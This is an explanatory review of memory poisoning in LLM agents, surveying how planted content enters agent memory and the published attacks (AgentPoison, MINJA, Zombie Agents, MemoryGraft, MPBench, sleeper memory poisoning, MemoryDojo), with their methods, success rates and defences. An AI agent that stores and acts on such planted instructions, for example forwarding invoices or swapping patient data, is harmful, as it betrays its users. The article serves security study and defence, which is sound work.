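# Memory Poisoning of AI Agents and the Review of Suspect Outputs

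## What is an agent's memory, and what does it mean to poison it?

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions (send an email, edit a file, book a flight) as well as produce text. Many agents also keep notes from one working session to the next. Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into those notes, so that the agent later treats it as reliable and acts on it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers counted a model as an agent if it could use a calculator. The word now usually implies planning, tool use and memory together.

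### Why a model needs a memory added to it

A trained language model is a fixed function from input text to output text, and using it does not change the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as f(x) → ŷ, where training has fixed f and any newer information must be included in the input x. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless". The input has a maximum size, called the context window, and a new session normally starts without the messages from earlier sessions.

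This is a handicap on long jobs. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that has to rediscover the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an agent's active memory with a long context window alone.

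Builders therefore store information outside the model and later copy parts of it into the input. Any store that an agent writes to in one session and reads from in a later one is long-term memory, which comes in several forms.

The simplest form of memory is a list of facts about the user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained such a list in April 2024 and added to it mainly when it received a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked.

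When the conversation history outgrows the context window, the system summarises the older part and keeps the summary. Each round of summarising loses detail. Du gives the example of an instruction from the first day of work never to call the production database directly, which survives the first round but is gone by the third.

Agents also keep records of what they tried in past tasks and how it turned out. Some agents turn a successful run into a procedure that they can load and follow again. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classes these procedures separately from stored facts and experiences, because a procedure directly governs what the agent executes, which makes it a more valuable target.

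Larger collections need a search step, usually retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the request the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input. RAG began with reference documents, but agents now also use it on their own logs, corrections and reflections. The search ranks passages by their similarity to the request and doesn't check whether they are true.

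Finally, coding agents load instruction files at start-up. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds for its coding agent, Claude Code. The first is a file of project rules and conventions that people write. The second is a set of notes that Claude writes for itself as it works, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these load into every session.

### The write-and-read cycle

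Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduce these designs to two operations. Let τₜ, the trajectory, be the record of session t: the user's request xₜ, each action the agent took, each observation that a tool returned, and the final response. Let Mₜ be the state of memory after session t, with M₀ empty. Then:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

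The update U is the memory write. It takes the old memory and the record of the session just finished and produces the new memory. It may also extract facts, merge entries or link them. Before a session, retrieval ρ takes the new request and the memory left by the previous session, and returns the context cₜ. The system joins cₜ to the request, and the model reads both as one input.

A harmless example, adapted from one of Du's, shows the cycle. On 5 January a user asks for a report and tells the agent to put the day before the month. That request, x₁, is part of τ₁, and the update writes a dated note of it into M₁. The user makes the same correction on 12 January and again on 1 February. After the third session the update merges the notes into one entry in M₃, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". (Du cautions that most systems need a prompt or a fixed rule to trigger this merging.) In the fourth session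 the user asks for the minutes of a meeting without mentioning dates. Retrieval finds the entry, the system places it in front of the request, and the agent writes the dates in the minutes with the day first.

Real products depart from the scheme in their timing. ChatGPT, for example, wrote its saved memories during the conversation rather than at the end. For an instruction file, ρ does hardly any selecting, since the same text loads for every request. But the scheme does show the source of the problem, which is that U works on the whole trajectory, including everything that tools returned, such as web pages, documents and emails from strangers.

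Yang and colleagues give an example similar to the date format one. An agent reads an email which falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory can store the claim as a user preference during the memory update and then apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. The stored entry looks much like the one about dates.

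### OWASP's definition

The usual reference for memory poisoning is *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of seventeen threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance for software builders. OWASP lists memory poisoning first, as T1, and defines it as exploiting an AI's short-term and long-term memory systems "to introduce malicious or false data and exploit the agent's context". According to the definition, this can lead to altered decisions and unauthorised operations.

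The wording is broad enough that "false data" includes content with no command in it, such as a wrong price or an invented refund policy. It also covers short-term memory, which disappears when the session ends. Most research concentrates on long-term memory, which Dash and colleagues call the primary target because its entries persist and the agent retrieves them without checking where they came from.

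Researchers also disagree about when an attack has succeeded. Dash and colleagues formally count a poisoning attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) require the content to enter the system, persist beyond the session, return to the model's input in a later session, and change what the agent does there. An entry that stays in the store but never returns to the model's input meets the first standard but not the second, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these events the researchers counted.

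### Three neighbouring problems

Memory poisoning is most closely related to prompt injection, which occurs when a model wrongly follows a piece of text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application. This works on that CV in that session, but to repeat it the attacker must get the text in front of the model again. Dash and colleagues point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write to the agent's memory.

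The two still overlap. Xie and colleagues argue that "indirect prompt injection" refers to the route by which hostile text arrives, while "memory poisoning" refers to what the text corrupts. An injected instruction is thus a common way to poison a memory. They compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites in which someone saves a malicious script in a site's database and the script runs later, when another visitor opens the page, whether or not the attacker is present.

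In training-data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material from which a model learns. The damage ends up in the model's parameters, where it can affect anyone who uses that model. Memory poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged, as in both equations above, and alters the text that one agent, or a group of agents with a shared store, will read. OWASP similarly distinguishes static data poisoning from poisoning that happens in real time, while the agent works. Deleting a poisoned entry takes far less work than retraining a model, but someone still has to find every copy. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it.

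Memories can also be wrong by mistake. OpenAI describes a user who mentions being in Singapore and asks where to have dinner. The trip ends but the memory stays, and weeks later a request for take-out near home brings up restaurants in Singapore. The statement was true when the system stored it. A model can also invent something, store it, and rely on it afterwards, which OWASP covers under a separate threat, T5, cascading hallucination. An entry is poisoned rather than mistaken if somebody planted it deliberately, but whoever inspects the memory can't reliably tell this from the text. They see only a claim that may or may not be right. When deciding whether to rely on an entry, it is often more useful to ask whether it is right than whether somebody planted it.

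### Why the model cannot tell a stored fact from a stored instruction

With an ordinary database, a programmer can mark a value as data, and the database engine will then never run it as a command, whatever it contains. David C explains that a language model has no such internal separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Dash and colleagues call the result "instruction-data boundary blindness", since the system prompt, the user's request, a retrieved document and an old memory all reach the model as a single flat sequence. They add that the model cannot reliably tell which part of a mixed input came from which source.

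Developers can train models to prioritize some instructions over others, and they can put markers around outside text. These measures make a model less likely to obey the wrong passage. David C objects that they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks it very possible that no one will ever solve the problem completely.

Memory makes the problem harder, and better markers would not fully solve it, because an agent's memory is supposed to influence what it does. "User prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is a fact about a person, but in practice it is also an instruction about how to write dates. A filter that removed everything capable of steering the agent would remove most of what makes memory useful. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that cross from one session to another, describes a case in which an imported note names a firm called Harbor Clearing for use in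 future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent completes it with Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The rule looks like an ordinary expense rule, and the fault is that it came from a note which, in the benchmark's words, "never had authority to set rules".

An entry's authority depends on where it came from, which its text often doesn't show. A summary may restate a stranger's sentence in the agent's own words and drop the source. Even legitimate rules have no special standing once they are in the input. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats both instruction files and its own notes "as context, not enforced configuration", and that anyone who wants to be certain of blocking an action should use a mechanism outside the model.

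### Store, discard or hold

The model cannot tell, as it reads, whether unverified content can be trusted, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the system should store and use such content, discard it, or hold it for review.

Agents commonly store information by default. Dash and colleagues find that they typically have no validation step between deciding to write to memory and writing to it. Storing by default takes little work and keeps everything useful, but it also keeps whatever an attacker has inserted.

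Discarding unverified entries would be safer but would make the agent a good deal less useful, though it is hard to say by how much. The drop in MemoryArena from over 80% to 45% came from removing the memory system altogether, so an agent that discarded only unverified entries would presumably lose less. But much of what an agent usefully learns comes from web pages, files and tool results that an outsider can write to.

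Holding lies between the two. The system quarantines a suspect output, which is content that has failed a check or whose source nobody has verified. The agent cannot use this content while it waits for a review gate to pass or reject it. Review depends on provenance, the record of an entry's source, author, session and time, because without it a reviewer can judge only the wording. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists five requirements for governing memory: visible provenance, authorisation of writes, limits on whose entries an agent may retrieve, the ability to roll memory back, and verified forgetting.

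Existing products mix these policies. Claude Code's automatic notes are on by default, and Claude writes them as it works, but an optional version of the set-up command shows the user a proposal before writing any instruction file. ChatGPT users can review and correct a summary of what the background process has stored, but by then the memory is already in use. Review before storage would prevent the agent from using unreviewed memories. However, a person or program would have to judge entries quickly enough for the agent to still have a useful memory, and a poisoned entry may read exactly like an ordinary preference about dates.

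## How does an attacker get false content into memory?

The agent updates its memory from the whole record of a session, so anyone who can get text into that record may get it into memory. Some researchers have also studied attackers who can write to the memory store directly. Published attacks differ most in how much access they require. An attack that needs only a public web page threatens far more agents than one that needs a database password.

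### The four write channels

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes by what sets off the write and what determines the stored content. They find four channels.

In an explicit write, the agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores what the instruction specifies. The instruction should come from the user, but the same words in a document can have the same effect. In a policy-driven write, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) contains a rule to save relevant information, and the model decides which incoming content qualifies. In a compaction write, the agent saves a summary of the conversation to long-term memory when the context window fills up or the session ends. In the fourth channel, the agent notices that it has completed a new kind of task or recovered from an error, and writes up the steps as a reusable skill.

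Only the explicit channel stores content more or less as given. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so an attacker has to make false content look worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues attribute the weakness of these channels to nine vulnerabilities. Two are the model's familiar failures to separate instructions from data and to keep track of sources. Two more are in the prompts that developers write. Rules about what to save are vague, as they were in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Compaction prompts usually don't include an instruction to treat outside material differently from the user's own words.

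The other five vulnerabilities are in the software around the model. The first two are the missing check before a write and the single input that mixes all sources. The third is that nothing inspects new skills. Fourth, an attacker can influence when compaction happens by supplying a document long enough to fill the context window and force a summary while the hostile passage is still in view. The fifth affects agents that revise their own skills, such as HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research. HERMES treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step that causes no error survives each revision, and later steps may come to depend on it.

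### Write access to the store

*AgentPoison*, the earliest attack described here, assumes the most access, with the attacker able to add a few entries to an agent's memory or reference collection. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is realistic because some agents use a retrieval service run by another company or draw on sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia.

With that access, an attacker can easily add entries to memory. It is harder to make the search return a planted entry at the right moment from among thousands of others, and an entry that is never returned has no effect. Chen and colleagues solve this with a trigger, a short phrase that appears in the planted entries and must also appear in the user's request. Because the search compares embeddings, the attacker looks for a phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it into a region where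 only the planted entries lie.

Let E(q ⊕ x) be the embedding of request q with trigger x added. Let c₁ to c_N be the centres of the clusters that ordinary entries form, and let Ē(x) be the average embedding of all requests that contain the trigger. Then define:

D(x) = the average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖ over requests and centres

S(x) = the average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖ over requests

The attacker chooses a trigger x to minimise λ·S(x) − D(x). D(x) is large when requests with the trigger lie far from ordinary entries, and S(x) is small when those requests lie close together, so that a new request with the same trigger will land among them. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The model must also be likely enough to take the attacker's chosen action when given the planted entries, and the request must read as natural text. The search starts from a phrase that suits the agent's task and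 replaces one token at a time, keeping the changes that help.

To do these calculations, an attacker needs access to the embedding model's internals (white-box access). But triggers tuned on one embedding model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through its interface.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 entries in the memory of a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, 4 in that of a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 in that of EHRAgent, which answers questions from health records and had 700 experiences. On average, the search returned only planted entries in 81.2% of trials. When it did, the agent produced the target action 59.4% of the time. Of all trials, 62.6% ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of only 0.74%.

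The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of over 80%, which is much closer to the retrieval figure than to the harm figure. Even the 62.6% may be too high, because the harm measure seems to include wrong answers that the agent would have given without any attack. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, an older attack used for comparison achieved full retrieval in only 1.2% of trials, yet scored 45.1% for final harm.

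A more serious limit is that somebody has to get the trigger into the user's request. An attacker who can both edit the store and influence what users type already has considerable control. Dash and colleagues exclude direct access to the store from their analysis.

### Queries to an agent with a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, called MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies. The attack requires only that the agent keep a single memory for all its users.

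The main example is a medical agent. The attacker wants requests about patient A to return patient B's data, which could lead to A taking the wrong medicine. The agent stores each request with the reasoning it produced, and later uses these records as worked examples for similar requests. The attacker therefore needs a record in which a normal request about A leads to reasoning about B, which the agent would not write unprompted.

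MINJA closes this gap in stages. The attacker adds text to a normal request to make the agent write a "bridging step" into its own reasoning, and the agent stores the result. A bridging step is a false statement that connects the two patients, such as a claim that A's data is now stored under B's name. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less of the added text, and the agent keeps producing the same reasoning because it now has its own earlier records as examples. By the end, the memory holds normal-looking requests paired with corrupted reasoning. Since those requests closely resemble what a real user would ask, the search is likely to find them.

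Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, the shopping agent RAP and their own question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each substitution, they mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of attack requests produced the malicious reasoning the attacker wanted stored, and 76.8% of victims' later requests led to the attacker's chosen reasoning. The rate for victims' requests ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

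The memories in these tests were very small. EHRAgent started with four records and the other agents with none. Chen and colleagues had earlier enlarged EHRAgent's memory from 4 entries to 700 because almost every attack they tried did well against the small one. Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. On the patient data, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% for medication requests and for shopping. A larger store of honest records therefore gives some protection on some tasks, though 100 requests is still few for a busy service.

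Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call the assumptions behind AgentPoison and MINJA impractical because the attacker needs access to either the memory store or the agent itself, and access to the agent would require the user's credentials. This objection is fair for a personal assistant with a private memory. It is weaker for a hospital or shop whose agent serves many people from one shared memory, because the attacker can use their own account.

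### Content that the agent reads

Dash and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only put text where the agent will read it, in a web page, document, email or tool result. This attacker cannot access the memory directly, pose as the user or find out which model the agent runs on. Yang and colleagues set similar limits in *MemoryDojo*. The false content enters through a tool result, while the system prompt, the user's requests and all later tool results stay unchanged.

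Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack under these conditions. Four of them work as follows:

- **Explicit command insertion** places an instruction to remember something in outside content, often in the form of a claim about what the user prefers.
- **Conditional command insertion** sets the instruction to take effect when the user next gives a common reply such as "yes".
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim in several places and wordings, so that the model takes it for an important point when it summarises.
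- **Policy-conformant fact injection** states something false as ordinary information and gives no instruction at all. The agent saves it because its own rules say to save useful facts.

The remaining two, false precedent insertion and skill-procedure insertion, rely on the agent's habit of copying what worked before.

Getting text into memory once may not be enough, because memories fall out of use. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind *MemoryDojo*, studies how planted text can last. The attacker only publishes web content, which the agent reads during a harmless task. The paper covers two kinds of memory, each with a different obstacle for the attacker.

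A sliding-window memory keeps recent text and drops the oldest, so planted text would normally disappear. The attacker therefore plants an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before each action, which brings in a fresh copy every time. A searchable memory keeps everything but returns only what resembles the current request, so text that the agent picked up while shopping would rarely come up when it books a flight. To get around this, the attacker embeds the same instruction in many sentences on common topics, so that almost any request will resemble at least one of them.

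Yang, He and colleagues tested agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. After exposing each agent to the page, they gave it 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often it carried out the malicious command. With the sliding window, three rounds of exposure were enough to keep the instruction in the window for the rest of the experiment, while ordinary injections dropped out once the window filled. With the searchable memory, they used 300 rounds of exposure and a database of 3,000 entries. The agent stored about 240 copies, and when the search returned 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

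The headline success rate of about 77% was for agents that stored their history word for word. The rate fell to about 12% for agents that stored written reflections on their experience, and to between 3% and 15% for those that stored refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues say that processing memories in these ways is not a valid defence, because the agent can still turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. That is true, but the attack is much less dependable against agents that process what they store, as many do.

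Torres and colleagues raise a different objection to the experiment. The searchable-memory attack needs the agent to store the same content hundreds of times, and they argue that simple deduplication, which removes repeated entries, would defeat it. *Zombie Agents* came out five months before this criticism and so does not answer it, but its design suggests a partial reply. The copies are embedded in differently worded sentences, so a filter that removes only identical entries could miss many of them. A filter that merges entries with similar meanings would have a better chance of catching them. The objection does not apply to the sliding-window result, which took only three rounds, but it weakens the paper's claim that a single exposure can lead to lasting control of an agent with a searchable memory. The paper supports that claim with two illustrative cases, a medical assistant and a shopping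 assistant, and gives no success rate for either.

An attacker may not need hundreds of copies. Torres and colleagues tested five existing memory designs by planting one email or calendar invitation per trial. The agents stored the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

### Measuring storage and later influence

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to compare the six classes. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones for measuring false alarms. Each attack case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or browsing the web, along with material that contains the planted text. When the session ends, a second language model checks whether the agent's memory holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then opens with a related request, and the benchmark checks whether the agent's response reflects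 the planted instruction.

This produces two rates. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the content reached the store. The second, which Dash and colleagues call the retrieval success rate, is the share of those cases in which the later response reflected the content, so it measures influence rather than retrieval. They ran OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings, both on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

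| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
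| Skill procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

An attack works only if both steps succeed. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES.

Since both agents used the same model, the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which hostile text easily reaches. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison, and that the features which help an agent on long jobs also help the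 attacker. The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison covers only two agents and one model, which is too little to show how quickly the risk grows as agents use memory more freely.

Summarising gave little protection. In *Zombie Agents* it removed most of the long, command-like text, but in MPBench the attacks aimed at summaries were the most successful at getting into HERMES's memory. This is probably because summaries drop wordy instructions and keep repeated claims.

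The test conditions also differ from normal use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark put the material in a labelled block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. In normal use, the agent would fetch the material itself and might get no such warning.

Dash and colleagues also tried four existing defences against prompt injection. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45% of harmless cases, PIGuard caught 38.33%, and DataFilter caught 23%. Retraining or adapting three of them for memory poisoning raised the share caught to 47.67% for PIGuard and 61% for CommandSans, but made PromptArmor slightly worse.

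The defences did better when the planted text contained recognisable commands or conditions. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of those attacks but only 42.50% of the ones that read as plain facts or records. Dash and colleagues say existing defences fail to cover memory poisoning, but their results show partial coverage, which is weakest when the text contains no command. Dong and colleagues had a related problem detecting MINJA attacks. When they prompted GPT-4o to look for the specific patient swap, it flagged 131 of 135 malicious requests on the patient data, but the same prompt caught none on the shopping agent. A general prompt to look for risk caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, but it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the patient data.

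### Records of past tasks

Agents that learn from experience look up similar past tasks that went well and follow the same steps. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a false record of success, which doesn't have to contain any commands. A similar task is enough to make the agent retrieve it, so the user's request needs no trigger.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested memory poisoning on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes, such as a README file. The document contains code that, when the agent runs it, builds a memory store of 110 task records. A hundred of these describe sound practice. The other ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside server, but are labeled as safe and validated.

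DataInterpreter searches its memory in two ways, by shared words and by similar meaning, and uses everything that either search returns. A false record therefore needs to match a request in only one of these ways. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

That figure covers retrieval alone. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. The attack also requires more access than it first appears to. The agent has to run code it finds in a document, and the attacker has to know which documents it will read, so Srivastava and He place the attack closer to a white-box or semi-white-box setting. An attacker whose code the agent will run could do a lot of damage without touching the memory, but poisoning the memory makes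 the effect last after the document is gone. Torres and colleagues also complain that *MemoryGraft*, like *Zombie Agents*, tested only its authors' own agent. This seems mistaken about *MemoryGraft*, because DataInterpreter is an existing agent and Srivastava and He ran it without changing its internal settings.

MPBench fills part of the gap because it uses plain-text false precedents and measures what the agent does afterwards. OpenClaw stored 31.67% of them, and 11.72% of those stored influenced a later session. HERMES stored 73.33%, and 35.45% of those influenced a later session. An attacker can therefore get false records into memory without any code, though most of the records each agent stored did not affect the later session.

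In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker arranges for a task to include a harmful step, such as fetching a settings file from the attacker's server, and the agent saves the whole sequence as a skill. HERMES saved such a skill in 58.33% of cases. Of the resulting skills, 61.67% influenced a later session, compared with 35.45% for false precedents. This difference is consistent with skills governing actions more directly.

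## How often do the attacks succeed on current systems?

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. Many papers lead with a success rate for just one of these stages, often the writing stage, which tends to have the highest rate.

### Multiplying the stages

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the chance that one attempt ends in harm as a product:

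P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

Each factor after the first is calculated only from the attempts that passed the previous stage. Retrieval does not guarantee the last step. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may ignore a retrieved memory, reject it, or follow stronger evidence in the current task.

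Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent writes the false entry in 90% of attempts, retrieves it in 30% of later sessions and acts on it in half of those. The attack would then cause harm in one later session in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5% of attempts. A paper that measured only writing would report 90% for the same attack.

However, the entry stays in memory. Once written, it has a 15% chance of causing harm in each session, so the chance of harm in at least one of ten sessions is 0.9 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰), or about 72%.

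This calculation assumes that each session carries the same 15% risk whatever happened in the others, which is probably not true. A false entry about invoices will come up repeatedly for an accountant and perhaps never for a novelist. In the extreme case, 15% of users would be affected in every session and the rest in none, so ten sessions would harm no more people than one. The more a user's sessions resemble each other, the further the ten-session figure falls from 72% towards 13.5%.

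### A false memory planted through a document

Pulipaka and colleagues study an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker tries to make an assistant store an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, but cannot see the memory, the system prompt or any later conversation. One language model wrote a reusable template for the attack text and revised it after a second model criticised its failures.

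The researchers tested the template on 700 pairs of documents and goals. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the goal was to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200 it was to change what an agent does with its tools. They tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

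The abstract gives writing rates of 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi-K2.6, both for conversational goals and with the assistant deciding what to save. To measure the later stages, the researchers opened new sessions without the document. Half contained a request related to the false memory, and half contained an unrelated one. A small separate model chose which stored memories to show the assistant. The table gives results for three of the models, with 100 attempts in each row.

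| Model | Goal | Later request | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Conversation | Related | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | Conversation | Unrelated | 100% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent action | Related | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent action | Unrelated | 85% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Conversation | Related | 99% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69% |
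| Kimi-K2.6 | Conversation | Unrelated | 100% | 7.0% | 14.3% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Agent action | Related | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Agent action | Unrelated | 81% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Conversation | Related | 72% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Conversation | Unrelated | 69% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent action | Related | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
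| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent action | Unrelated | 3% | 0% | none to count | 0% |

In these results, an attack's success depended most on the subject of the later request. Attacks on GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 succeeded more often than not when the user asked about something related to the false memory, and almost never otherwise. The overall risk to a user therefore depends on how often they ask about that subject, and an attacker can succeed more often by choosing a common one. The study does not measure how often users make related requests, because it fixed the share at half.

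The low figures for unrelated requests also depend on how the system retrieves memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the selecting model with an embedding search over 40 to 60 memories, the search returned the agent-action memories at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. They estimate the attack would then succeed for up to 27.5% of unrelated requests. When the system instead loaded every memory into the input, as they say ChatGPT does, the figure reached 11%.

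The abstract also reports that poisoned memories caused the intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations "among successful retrievals". The introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is how often agents acted on the memory once it was in their input, and only for related requests. Across related and unrelated requests, agents acted on the memory in 546 of 1,200 runs (45.5%).

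For conversational goals, "acted on" includes some weak effects. A judge model rated the false memory's influence on each reply from 1 (no influence) to 4, and anything above 1 counted. Of GPT-5.5's replies, 27% scored above 1, but only 18.5% scored 3 or 4.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 trials, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that real products can be poisoned, but not how often a new attack would work. They also measure only whether the assistants stored the false memory.

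### One poisoned result in a long run of tasks

*Hidden in Memory* tests one later session per attempt, while the benchmark *MemoryDojo* tests an agent over many sessions. Yang and colleagues joined tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, into 155 runs of 3 to 60 sessions. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The agent stays within one of these domains in 93 runs and works across all four in another 31. The last 31 repeat the mixed runs with about 50 ordinary conversations already loaded into memory.

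The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The goals include getting the agent to send $10 to a certain bank account and to recommend a certain hotel. Every session starts with an empty context window, so the text can affect later sessions only through memory.

The benchmark covers five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM stores each session as a note and links related notes.
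- Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations between them.
- Letta combines searchable archives with a core block that the model sees in every session.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts.
- Memora extracts facts and links them to the full record of the session they came from.

Yang and colleagues ran every setting on GPT-5.6-Luna. They tested a plain version of the attack text and a refined version, which another model had revised for each memory system using feedback from practice runs. The table covers runs within one domain, and its writing and retrieval figures are for the refined text.

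| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, share of later sessions | Later tasks affected: plain / refined | Runs affected at least once: plain / refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 21.02% / 44.01% | 45.70% / 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.61% | 7.76% / 9.31% | 24.73% / 30.11% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 15.30% / 46.26% | 16.67% / 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 7.90% / 21.02% | 14.52% / 39.78% |
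| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 20.38% / 29.76% | 38.71% / 66.67% |

Graphiti saved the false content to memory every time but had the fewest affected tasks. It stores the whole session, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, and these often omit the planted instruction. Mem0 saved the false content least often, probably because it reduces each session to a few facts.

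The last two columns show how the effects build up. With the refined text, Letta had 328 affected tasks out of 709, all in 47 of the 93 runs. That is about seven in each affected run, and an average run had fewer than eight later tasks. The attack thus tended to affect most of a run or none of it. If the sessions had been independent, a rate this high would have affected about nine runs in ten. Letta's core block is a likely reason for the clustering, since an instruction that gets into it appears in every later session. Memora's affected tasks were more scattered, with about three in each affected run.

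Agents also made new copies of the false content. An agent that retrieves and follows the instruction may record that it did so, and this record can carry the instruction into later sessions. With the refined text on A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved false content retrieved at least one such later copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message make an instruction look like an established requirement.

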